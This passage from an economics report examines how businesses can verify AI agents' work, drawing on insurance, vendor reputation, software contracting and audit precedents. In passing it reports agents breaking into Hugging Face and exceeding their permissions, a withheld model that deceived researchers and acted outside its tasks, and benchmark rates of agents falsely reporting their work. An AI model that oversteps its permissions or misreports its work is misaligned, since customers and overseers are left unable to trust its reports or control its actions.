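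The claim that insurers can improve safety is strongest for large, visible harms. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts, such as inspections, risk-based premiums and refusals to cover careless firms, outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages. Trout finds the most potential in catastrophes that harm outsiders, and much less in small losses and in accidents that harm a product's own users, where customers and courts already push firms to take care.

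Most faults in delegated work cause only small losses to a paying customer, so by this analysis insurance should add little. The reasoning is weaker for work that buyers can't judge. Trout says insurers might correct this kind of information gap, and an insurer with its own testing staff could know more about an agent than most customers do. But that knowledge is worth paying for only if the insurer expects claims.

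Malpractice insurance for anesthesiologists is the most encouraging precedent. Insurers shared their claims records with the profession, which used them to develop safer practices, and doctors who adopted these practices paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, anesthesia deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients to one in 100,000. Trout and colleagues say many experts consider the program a major cause of the decline, although equipment and training also improved over those decades. In anesthesia, however, a serious failure usually causes death or brain injury within hours, and the patient's family knows about it.

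### The lesson from cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is a closer comparison, because it also covers fast-changing software risks that insurers struggle to measure. Insurers were slow to require better security, though their agreed minimum controls now include multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. According to Trout and colleagues, competition for customers made it hard for any one insurer to demand more than its rivals, and the industry lacked shared standards. Then a surge in ransomware, attacks that lock files until the victim pays, drove premiums up abruptly in 2020 and 2021.

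This suggests that insurers can spread a cheap, effective safeguard once its absence costs them money. The evidence doesn't establish how many attacks the requirement prevented, and businesses also adopted the same measures because regulators and customers asked for them. Insurance still paid only 28% of an insured business's losses in an average breach.

Trout cites scholars who doubt that insurers make good regulators. They have documented insurers that charged too little in order to win customers, or that encouraged superficial compliance to avoid liability. Two surveys suggest that AI insurers could also charge too little. In one, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In the other, only one business in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The gap suggests that underwriters may not be inspecting policyholders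 closely, although the samples differ and the underwriters may have picked better-run firms.

Even the success with login security may not carry over to hidden faults in finished work. A ransomware attacker announces the loss and demands payment, so the insurer soon learns which safeguards were missing.

### More checks or fewer?

So far, AI insurance has added some checks of agents and replaced some that customers would have done themselves. Without it, some vendors might not have paid for the certifications that come with Armilla's policies or the tests for AIUC-1. But these assess an agent's general behavior rather than its work on a particular job, and customers may treat the certificate as a reason to stop asking questions. No insurer appears to have published a discount for agents if an auditor has compared their reports of their work with their logs.

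Businesses often test an AI system in a trial, or proof of concept (POC), before buying it. Munich Re, which sells insurance for AI systems, tells vendors that it can replace this check: "why perform lengthy POCs when the outcome is insured?" A customer that skips the trial saves time but relies on the insurer's evidence about the agent instead of its own.

The same product can require more measurement after the sale, because a policy that pays when accuracy falls below an agreed level is worthless unless somebody measures accuracy. Measuring it is practical for a system that detects payment fraud, because customers report many of the fraudulent charges it misses. It is much harder for a market study or a software migration. If the buyer and insurer agreed to have an independent reviewer check a random sample of jobs, the policy would pay for faults that nobody had complained about, and its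 price would include the cost of finding them.

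## Brand reputation and competition between AI vendors

A business that cannot check an agent's work, and has no insurer that will check it, can still choose a vendor with a good reputation. This is sensible if the vendor would lose more from a damaged reputation than it would gain from careless work.

### How a brand can replace checking

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when this holds. They consider sellers who can secretly lower the quality of their goods and whom no court will punish. As in the relational-contract model, only the loss of future profit deters such a seller, so it keeps its promise if

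m / r ≥ G,

where m is the yearly profit its name brings in, r is the rate at which it discounts future income, and G is what it gains by cutting corners. The premium that buyers pay for a brand is the seller's stake. The relational-contract model considered one customer at a time, while a brand puts the profit from all of them at risk.

A seller's stake doesn't include assets it could use or sell under another name. A disgraced AI company could rent out its data centers, but it couldn't resell an advertising campaign for its own name. Klein and Leffler therefore treat heavy advertising as a sign that a seller is likely to keep its promises.

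Their condition assumes that bad quality always comes to light and that every customer then leaves. If the chance of exposure is d and the share of customers who leave is s, the condition becomes

d × s × m / r ≥ G.

Suppose a vendor earns $20 million a year from its brand name, which makes the name worth $200 million at a 10% discount rate. Skipping the work needed to make its agent's reports truthful would save the vendor $10 million. If it is certain to be exposed, the vendor stays honest as long as at least 5% of its customers would leave. If the chance of exposure is one in five, at least 25% would have to leave.

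Trusting a brand also means assuming that the seller is as honest in work customers can't judge as in the work that earned its reputation. That assumption was partly true of the computer shops in Berlin. It is reasonable for AI agents if the vendor can't tell which jobs customers will inspect, but not if training mainly improves work that people can grade. Claude Opus 5's reports, for example, were much less truthful on long tasks than on short ones.

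A vendor's reputation also carries over from older models to newer ones, which may be worse at some tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on a general index of capability, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). But it scored 14 points lower on a test of questions about code, because it was more likely to leave key facts out of its answers. A customer who trusted the older model's answers about code and upgraded to the newer model would have received less complete answers.

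### Do vendors compete on honesty?

Vendors publish honesty scores in system cards, the documents in which they describe a model's tests and risks. In the 2025 card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported that an automated monitor flagged deception in 2.1% of GPT-5's responses in ChatGPT conversations, compared with 4.8% for o3. This deception included false claims about tools used or work done. These averages cover ordinary conversations, so they are a poor guide to long, tedious jobs. Each vendor also designs its own tests, which makes vendors hard to compare.

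AI vendors also advertise honesty and alignment. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduced the company's "most aligned model" and told customers they could delegate tasks to it "with greater confidence". After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI had built a new test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A model that stays within its permissions can still misreport its work, but Astra also gave few deceptive reports in the independent *AgentDecept* test.

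Two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gave alignment less prominence. It opens with better results at lower cost and covers safety and alignment in the sixth of its seven sections, just before prices. Buyers also have reason to be careful with vendors' own numbers. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that OpenAI raised some of GPT-6 Astra's published scores after the launch and kept changing others.

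OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a vendor will give something up for honesty. OpenAI had planned to offer the model in October through ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, and expected it to do more complex tasks with less human help, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks in internal tests. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

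OpenAI gave up a product designed for delegated long tasks because it couldn't trust the model with them. The loss was limited, since GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale earlier that month and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. The decision is also weak evidence about demand, because customers never had the chance to accept or refuse the model. OpenAI may have feared losing customers, but after the break-in it also had reason to fear lawsuits and regulators.

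### Guess rates and market share

Buyers can compare one kind of honesty across vendors. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them difficult factual questions and counts how often they guess instead of admitting that they don't know. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong guesses among the questions a model didn't answer correctly. The October figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026):

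| Model | Guess rate | Month of guess rate | Score on the capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | November | about 62 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% | November | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | October | 59 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | October | 60 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | October | 50 |

A low guess rate isn't enough to make a model useful. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, at 1%. A buyer also has to consider how much a model knows. For example, a model that knows 65% of the answers and guesses on 59% of the rest is wrong about 21% of the time. One that knows 45% and guesses on 4% of the rest is wrong only 2% of the time, but leaves more than half of the questions unanswered. The test also doesn't measure whether an agent reports truthfully on its own work.

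The index that many buyers see gives little weight to honesty. Admitting ignorance counts for 5% of the total score, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). If that part is 100 minus the guess rate, cutting GPT-6.2 Astra's rate from 59% to 4% would raise its total score by less than three points. A vendor seeking a higher rank has more to gain from improving at coding, which counts for 25%.

Google didn't charge a premium for Argon, its low-guessing model, at launch. In September, Argon tied with GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version of the index, partly because it hallucinated less. With a 50% discount from Google, Argon cost $1.99 per test task, compared with $3.26 for Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). At full price, Argon would have cost about a fifth more than Astra.

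Market share can't show whether buyers valued Argon's restraint, because Google initially offered the model only to selected users. By November 19, Google had replaced Argon in its Gemini app with Gemini 4 Neon. The headline of Constantin (2026), *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, sums up Neon's appeal. Google's position before Argon was weak. *7月美国AI消费* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese article, reports that 6.2% of the businesses tracked by the payments company Ramp paid Google for AI in July. That figure is too low, because some companies get Google's AI through its Workspace office software.

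In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost roughly $10 per million tokens, twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* (2026). Fable 5 misled in 40% of all its runs on OverclaimBench, and Sol in 56%. Yet businesses spent only about three-quarters as much on Fable 5 as on Sol, so they bought well under half as many tokens.

Few businesses could have known about the difference, so this doesn't prove that they rejected honesty. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, blamed Fable 5's price and data retention rules (quoted in Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*). Anthropic had angered some customers by warning them that it had to keep their Fable data for 30 days. Businesses may therefore care about trust when it depends on a term they can read before they buy.

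### Business customers after a public failure

The break-in at Hugging Face gave OpenAI's customers a well-publicized reason to doubt OpenAI's agents. Ramp's payment records cover the months before and after the break-in. The table shows the share of businesses that paid each company. Its figures come from Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), Ramp's later reports, and Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). The September figures are calculated from the changes reported for October.

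| Month in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| June | 39.5% | 42.4% |
| July (break-in) | 39.7% | 43.5% |
| August | 39.8% | 43.8% |
| September | 40.6% | 43.7% |
| October | 40.6% | 44.8% |

OpenAI's share rose by 1.1 percentage points in four months, while Anthropic's rose by 2.4. The break-in probably didn't cause the difference, because Anthropic had already gained 1.5 points on OpenAI in June alone. If it did cause the whole difference, OpenAI has about 3% fewer business customers than it would have had. In the invented example, a loss that small is not enough to keep a vendor honest, even if exposure is certain.

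Spending doesn't show customers leaving in large numbers either. *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum* (Chang, 2026) reports that OpenAI gained ground on Anthropic in business spending that summer. In October, spending on tokens grew by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic.

Anthropic had a similar experience in April, when it admitted that changes it had made were behind customers' complaints about Claude Code. That month its share of Ramp's businesses rose to 34.4%, passing OpenAI's 32.3% for the first time, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). (Ramp's later figures seem to use a different base, so the April shares shouldn't be compared with those in the table.)

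Customers may have punished OpenAI considerably more than these records show. A company counts as a customer in any month it pays anything, so it could move most of its work elsewhere and still be counted. New customers can also replace those who leave. OpenAI released better models and cut prices after July, which may have hidden some losses. The agents attacked another company during a test, so customers may not have thought their own work was at risk. A vendor caught giving false reports to paying customers might lose many more of them.

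Ramp's data records payments by more than 70,000 US companies, but the sample leans toward technology firms and leaves out many large enterprises. Menlo Ventures, which has invested heavily in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on language models and OpenAI 27%. Menlo gains if others believe Anthropic is winning. Ramp isn't entirely neutral either, because Founders Fund and Khosla Ventures have invested in both Ramp and OpenAI.

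### Why customers stay

Customers who stay after a failure may think the vendor has the best model. Capability can move business customers quickly. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026) reports that about 32% of Ramp's businesses paid OpenAI in April 2025 and under 8% paid Anthropic, and that Anthropic was ahead a year later. Anthropic also presented itself as the safer company then, so its growth fits the market argument. But Kahn attributed that growth mostly to performance, and the later swing toward GPT-5.6 Sol is easier to explain by quality and price than by honesty.

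Switching costs matter more for companies that have built their own systems on a vendor's tools, because they have to rewrite and retest their agents before they can leave. Marshall's *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (2026) reports that 52 of the 75 companies in VentureBeat's August survey that used OpenAI's tools for building agents had made them their main platform, compared with 17 of the 45 that used Anthropic's equivalent. Other companies have annual contracts or spending commitments, so a failure in July might not affect their purchases until the following year.

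Many other companies could switch easily because they already pay both vendors. In October, 44.8% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, but 56.8% paid for any AI. At least 28.6% therefore paid both, or about half of the businesses that bought AI. These companies could give both agents the same jobs, compare each agent's reports with its logs, and send more work to the more truthful one. Ramp's data don't show whether any of them do this.

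A small group of customers has most of the power to reward vendors for honesty. About 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, and Kharazian describes them as largely venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services. Many of them can check much of an agent's work. This supports the argument that the market will reward honesty, because vendors have to satisfy customers who can catch false reports. But these customers have less need to pay for a vendor's reputation for honesty. Businesses that need it more because they can't check the work, such as dental practices, bring in too little revenue to have much influence.

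### Cheap models that anyone can download

Many US companies also use models from developers that have almost no stake in their satisfaction. Start-ups and Fortune 500 companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, effective and easy to customize, according to a congressional investigation described in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another House committee examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. Airbnb's assistant runs on a customized version of Alibaba's Qwen and handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

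Airbnb and DoorDash hadn't paid a Chinese developer for these models. In Klein and Leffler's terms, the developer earns no profit from such a customer, so it has none to lose if the model misleads that customer. The security expert Mark Montgomery told Smalley that companies "will, as always, ignore security and safety issues" to lower their initial costs.

That judgment is too harsh if applied to honesty. A company that downloads a model can test the exact version it will use for as long as it likes, and the developer can't change it afterward. Buyers don't necessarily get less truthful reports, either. On OverclaimBench, the open-weight GLM-5.3 did about as well as the much more expensive Claude Fable 5. Airbnb can also measure some of its assistant's failures, because guests complain when an answer is wrong.

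Open-weight models have replaced few purchases from well-known vendors so far. Ramp's best indicator of their adoption is the share of businesses paying for AI that use platforms offering many companies' models, including Chinese ones. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (Ramp, 2026) reports that this share rose from 4.5% in January to 6.4% in August. In June, 96.4% of the businesses using these platforms also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. The indicator misses companies that run downloaded models on their own servers, but it also counts some that use the platforms only for American models.

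Cheap models can weaken the protection a brand gives customers, even customers who never use those models. The average price businesses paid per million tokens fell by 41% between March and September, and Kharazian reported that it fell another 21% in a single month that autumn. If vendors' costs fall just as fast, their profit per token shrinks, though they may make up for it by selling more. If competition pushes prices down faster than costs, vendors have less future profit to lose by cutting corners. Businesses still spent 69.5% of their model budgets on the most capable models in October, so vendors can charge more for capability. But spending is growing in customer support, where Kharazian expects companies to choose cheaper and faster models.

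## Precedents: outsourced software, auditing and other professional services

Long before AI agents, businesses bought work they could not fully judge. Software contractors, auditors and doctors sell such work, and their customers have had decades to decide which protections are worth paying for.

### How companies pay software contractors

A company that orders custom software usually chooses between two kinds of contract. Under a fixed-price contract, the two sides agree on a specification and a price, and the contractor bears the extra cost if the job takes longer than planned. Under a time-and-materials contract, the customer pays for the hours worked and so bears that cost. A contractor on a fixed price has a reason to work fast, but also to skimp where the customer won't notice. Hourly pay removes that reason to skimp, but the contractor earns more by working slowly. AI vendors' prices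 carry similar risks, since charging by the token resembles time and materials, and charging by outcome resembles a fixed price.

Banerjee and Duflo (2000), in *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting*, used a survey of 125 Indian software firms to study 230 of their projects. Neither side knows how difficult a project is until the work starts, and if it costs more than planned, each can blame the other. Olken (2008), in *Firms and Contracts Lecture 1*, explains that a fixed price protects the customer from a contractor that runs up costs, but puts all the risk on the contractor and gives the customer an incentive to misbehave, for example by demanding extra features. Contractors therefore prefer to be paid for time and materials, and customers agree only if they trust the contractor.

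The survey largely fits this account. Young firms were much more likely than older ones to work for a fixed price, and they tended to pay a larger share of any overrun. Firms working for a repeat customer tended to pay a smaller share, although repeat business had no clear effect on the type of contract. The differences Banerjee and Duflo could measure between projects, clients and firms didn't explain the pattern. But age is an imperfect measure of reputation, because older firms may simply be more skilled.

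Customers in this market rewarded vendors with good reputations by giving them time-and-materials contracts, which earn offshore vendors higher profits on average, according to *On Vendor Preferences for Contract Types in Offshore Software Projects*. AI vendors have less to gain in this way. New and established vendors alike already charge by the token, so customers have no stricter contract to relax for a vendor they trust.

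Large buyers also use several contracts between the two extremes. Fink, Lichtenstein and Wyss (2013), in *Ex post adaptations and hybrid contracts in software development services*, examined 270 contracts that a large European bank signed between 2000 and 2003:

| Contract | Share of contracts | Vendor's average earlier business with the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price, no changes allowed | 16% | $0.4 million |
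| Fixed price, with a procedure for changes | 51% | $4.6 million |
| Part fixed price, part time and materials | 12% | $5.8 million |
| Time and materials, up to a maximum price | 5% | $3.7 million |
| Time and materials, no maximum | 16% | $7.1 million |

The bank gave the strictest version of each contract to the vendors it knew least. When Fink and colleagues ignored the two strict versions and compared only the broad types, earlier business with the bank predicted the choice of contract less well. This may be why Banerjee and Duflo found no clear effect of repeat business on contract type.

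The bank also tied payments to milestones. Fixed-price contracts that allowed changes averaged 2.6 milestones, and time-and-materials contracts without a maximum averaged 0.6. The bank's managers said they kept strictly to the agreed deadlines, acceptance procedures and payments. Unlike payment by the token, staged payment lets the customer withhold money if a stage goes wrong.

Before paying, a customer can run an acceptance test, which checks the finished software against the agreed requirements. Arora and Asundi's *Quality Certification and the Economics of Contract Software Development* (1999) reports that in a typical Indian export project of the 1990s, the client or final user ran this test itself and the contractor did the other testing. These customers paid to verify whatever they could specify. An acceptance test would still have missed most of the faults in Patel and colleagues'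 sample, which the projects' own tests had already missed.

### Did process certificates predict quality?

Many Indian firms also had their working methods certified. ISO 9001, an international quality standard, requires a firm to document its procedures and show an outside auditor that it follows them, but the firm chooses the procedures. One manager told Arora and Asundi that a firm could meet the standard and consistently produce low-quality products. The Capability Maturity Model (CMM), from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, is more demanding, with five levels and prescribed practices for each.

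Arora and Asundi interviewed more than 20 Indian software firms and 12 of their American clients, and analyzed data on 95 firms. Most firms saw ISO certification as a marketing tool. An official at the industry association said many foreign companies looking for a supplier asked for a list of the 20 to 25 largest firms plus every other certified firm. A small firm could therefore get onto the list by being certified.

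Certification helped firms grow, but there was weaker evidence that it let them earn more for their size. Some clients admitted that they often didn't pay more for higher quality, and most said the supplier's main reward was further contracts. Similarly, buyers in the laboratory markets bought more often from liable sellers but paid them hardly any more.

The certificate was also cheap. For a firm with 200 employees and $5 million to $6 million in revenue, the audit cost about $4,000, not counting the time spent preparing. A certificate that cheap distinguishes good firms from bad ones only if the bad ones find the preparation much harder. By 1999, so many firms had the certificate that some managers thought it had lost much of its value.

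There is better evidence that CMM levels are related to quality. Donald Harter, Mayuram Krishnan and Sandra Slaughter (2000) studied 30 products from one large IT company and found higher quality where the development process had reached a higher level. The certificate may also identify firms that were already better. Gopal and Gao (2009), in *Certification in the Indian Offshore IT Services Industry*, found that more cost-effective firms and exporters were more likely to seek it. But firms used it heavily for marketing too. Of some 70 companies worldwide that had announced reaching the top level, about 50 were in India, and they promoted the rating aggressively, according to Computerworld's *What's in a CMM rating?*

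### Who pays for an audit

Investors can't inspect a company's books, and managers who are doing badly have a reason to make the accounts look better. An auditor examines a sample of the records and gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair. Each investor would benefit from an audit even if others paid for it, so the company pays. It can recover the cost if investors and banks then offer it better terms. But the auditor then depends on fees from the company it judges. Zeltser raised the same concern about AI vendors that choose and pay their own certifiers.

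Much of today's demand for audits comes from the law. The United States has required public companies to have their accounts audited since the 1930s, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 added checks on their internal controls. But the economist George Benston found that 82% of companies on the New York Stock Exchange already had an outside auditor in 1926. Michael Minnis (2011) also found that private US companies, which usually don't legally need an audit, paid less interest on loans if they had one. Lenders were therefore willing to pay, through lower interest rates, for verification that the law did not require.

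Companies also pay extra for a famous auditor. Allen Craswell, Jere Francis and Stephen Taylor (1995) found that the eight largest audit firms charged Australian companies about 30% more than smaller firms did. The extra money may not buy a better audit. Alastair Lawrence, Miguel Minutti-Meza and Ping Zhang (2011) compared similar US companies and found no significant difference in three measures of audit quality between clients of the four largest firms and clients of smaller ones. Clients may be paying for an auditor that investors recognize, or one with enough money to pay damages if the accounts turn out to be false.

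### Arthur Andersen and the value of a name

Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest audit firms when its client Enron, an energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts. Enron had paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, while Andersen's worldwide revenue was more than $9 billion a year. By Klein and Leffler's reasoning, Andersen should have refused to approve the accounts, because it had far more to lose than to gain. But the partners who worked for Enron depended on that one client much more than the whole firm did, and a firm's large stake in its brand protects customers only if the people doing the work share that stake.

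In January 2002, Andersen admitted that it had destroyed Enron documents. Prosecutors charged it in March, a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in June, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

Criminal charges threatened Andersen's right to audit public companies, so clients had to leave whatever they thought of its work. The collapse is therefore weaker evidence that reputation disciplines auditors than is often claimed, and researchers have looked instead at what happened before the charges. Paul Chaney and Kirk Philipich (2002) found that shares in Andersen's other clients fell by about 2% in the three days after it admitted destroying documents. Karen Nelson, Richard Price and Brian Rountree (2008) replied that other market news at the time could explain the fall.

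A Japanese case separates the effect of reputation from that of lawsuits more clearly, because auditors in Japan had little reason to fear being sued. In 2006, the country's financial regulator suspended the large audit firm ChuoAoyama for two months over false accounts at the cosmetics company Kanebo. Douglas Skinner and Suraj Srinivasan (2012) found that about a quarter of the firm's clients left. OpenAI, by comparison, might have lost roughly 3% of its business customers after the Hugging Face break-in. The prospect of losing a quarter of its customers would keep the AI vendor in the earlier brand example honest even if the chance of exposure were only one in five. However, ChuoAoyama's clients had a regulator to investigate for them and announce the result.

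### What inspectors find when they check the auditors

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also created a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects a selection of each firm's audits. The PCAOB's main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion. The table shows this deficiency rate for the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). The figures for 2020 and 2021 come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, and the rest from CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026).

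| Inspection year | Big Four deficiency rate |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

Smaller firms did worse than the Big Four. The PCAOB put the rate across all inspected firms at 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. In the 2025 inspections, it was 34% at BDO and 33% at Grant Thornton, the next two firms in size (Ho and Flook, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, 2026). Inspectors also found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected that year (Bloomberg Tax, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026).

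Inspectors choose audits largely by risk, so a typical audit is probably better than these rates suggest. The PCAOB (2026) also warns in its report on Deloitte that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the accounts were wrong. An auditor with too little evidence is like an agent that skips files and reports a complete review. The conclusion may be correct, but the customer has paid for checks that never happened.

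The sharp improvement in 2025 is hard to interpret. EY, whose rate fell from 28% to 5% in a year, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post calculates that chance would produce a fall as large as the Big Four's only once in 14,000 times, and suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The post calls this explanation speculative, because the law keeps the inspection process secret. Enforcement also weakened. The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

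Companies that value careful audits might be expected to leave auditors with bad inspection results, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman (2010) found that companies didn't treat inspection reports published by the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, as a useful sign of quality. Albert Nagy (2014) found that audit firms lost market share after the PCAOB published criticisms of their quality controls, which it does only if a firm fails to fix the problems within a year. Clients seem to respond more to an unusual public warning than to routine inspection reports.

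### Security reports that nobody checks

Software companies buy another kind of audit, mostly because their customers insist on it. A SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion on how a company protects its customers' data, using criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report must cover security. The company can choose to add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", meaning whether a system processes data completely and accurately. A Type I report covers the design of the company's safeguards on one date. For a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether the safeguards worked over a period, usually three months to a year.

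No general law requires SOC 2 reports, so their use is good evidence that businesses demand verification from suppliers. But a buyer who asks for a report may care more about having it than about its contents. In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused the start-up Delve, which helps companies obtain such reports, of selling fake compliance. The writer alleged that Delve invented evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions, which audit firms then approved without a real audit (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026). *The Delve Scandal* (Captain Compliance, 2026), a blog post by a vendor of compliance software, puts the price of Delve's packages at $6,000 to $15,000 and describes 494 leaked SOC 2 reports.

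These are allegations, and some of the practices may be common. A commenter in a Hacker News thread about Delve wrote that most such services supply pre-filled documents. If the allegations are true, many customers accepted the reports without noticing anything wrong, because a fake report can look the same as a genuine one.

Better evidence of sham audits comes from the accounting firm BF Borgers. In May 2024, the SEC found that the firm had failed to follow audit standards in its work on more than 1,500 company filings. Its staff had copied the previous year's working papers, changed the dates and presented them as new. The firm and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, paid $14 million in penalties, and the SEC permanently barred both from auditing public companies. The companies that hired the firm had formally met their legal duty to have an auditor.

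### Licences, lawsuits and professional norms

Doctors, lawyers and accountants need a licence, which sets a minimum level of training and gives them something to lose. But on a large website for home repairs, Chiara Farronato and colleagues (2020) found that a verified licence mattered little to customers compared with prices and reviews. Stricter licensing rules were associated with higher prices but not with more satisfied customers. A licence may matter more in medicine, where patients are worse judges of the work.

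Most victims of malpractice never sue, which weakens lawsuits as a deterrent to the careless professionals that licensing misses. Russell Localio and colleagues (1991) compared patients' records from New York hospitals with malpractice claims and estimated that fewer than 2% of injuries caused by negligence led to a claim. If vendors of AI agents faced claims as rarely, a fault that cost a customer $50,000 would cost the vendor less than $1,000 on average.

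Professional norms fill part of this gap. Many engineers and doctors work carefully even when nobody will inspect the result, because they would be ashamed not to. A customer can't buy such a norm separately, but gets it by hiring someone from the profession. The nearest equivalent in an AI agent is training that makes it honest even in work nobody checks.

### What changes when the contractor is an AI agent

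Borgers lost the right to audit public companies, but an agent that invents a test result has no career or licence to lose. It also doesn't keep the money or time it saves by skipping work, so its incentives during a job are the same under a fixed price as under an hourly rate. Contract terms can influence only the vendor, which decides how to train the next model, so they protect the customer less than they would if the contractor's owner did the work. This is a reason to verify the work rather than rely on the agent's conscience, and to seek warranties large enough to make the vendor change its training. A vendor that does so can correct every copy of its agent at once, which no professional body can do with its members.

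Copies of an agent also share their faults. A large audit firm employs careful and careless people, so a bad audit in one office reveals little about the work of another. But a fault in one agent's work may also be present in every similar job the same model has done, and a test that one customer writes to catch it can protect all the others. Each dollar spent on checking therefore provides more information about agents than about human contractors, as long as the reviewer doesn't share the agent's faults. Shared faults also make insurance riskier to sell.

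An agent's work can be recorded much better than a professional's. Auditors write their own working papers, which is how the audit firm BF Borgers could reuse old ones. An agent's work is logged automatically, so a customer could pay for each milestone only if the log matches the agent's report. This would help buyers of file reviews or software tests more than buyers of advice.

The greatest advantage is that a buyer can test an agent thousands of times before hiring it. Telling the two migration agents apart takes about 900 migrations with each, more than most human contractors could finish in a career. If each attempt cost $4, as in *VeriHarness*, all the tests would cost about $7,200. The company could pay up to $1,250 more per migration for the safer agent, so the tests would pay for themselves after six migrations. A realistic migration would cost more to run, and the company would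 need test cases with known answers to score the results. It would also have to assume that the agents behave the same way in tests and at work.

Test results go out of date quickly, because vendors release new models every few months. Customers of human contractors face a milder version of this problem when staff leave. Indian software firms commonly lost 20% or more of their staff each year in the 1990s, according to Arora and Asundi, and customers still relied on the firms' reputations. An AI vendor's reputation is a weaker guide if an update changes the model behind all of its agents on the same day. Frequent testing would solve this, but a business that publishes its test results helps competitors that paid nothing. Investors face the same problem with audits, and the usual solution is to make the seller pay for them.

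Buyers are less likely, however, to pay for human review when the work itself is cheap. The European bank's contracts averaged about $316,000, so a few thousand dollars for an acceptance test added little to the bill. If an agent migrates 1,000 files for $1,000, the $4,000 human review cancels much of the saving from using an agent. Such businesses are likely to choose automated checks where they exist, and a refund clause or a familiar brand where they don't.

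Most agent work also has no outsider demanding that it be checked, and such demands sustain the market for audits. Investors, lenders and corporate customers ask for audited accounts or a SOC 2 report because they would otherwise have to take the company's word, and they can refuse to do business without these documents. When a dental practice uses an agent to write a database script, usually nobody outside the practice asks whether the agent's report was true. A contractor that uses agents for client work is more likely to be asked, because its clients can demand the logs or test results before they pay.
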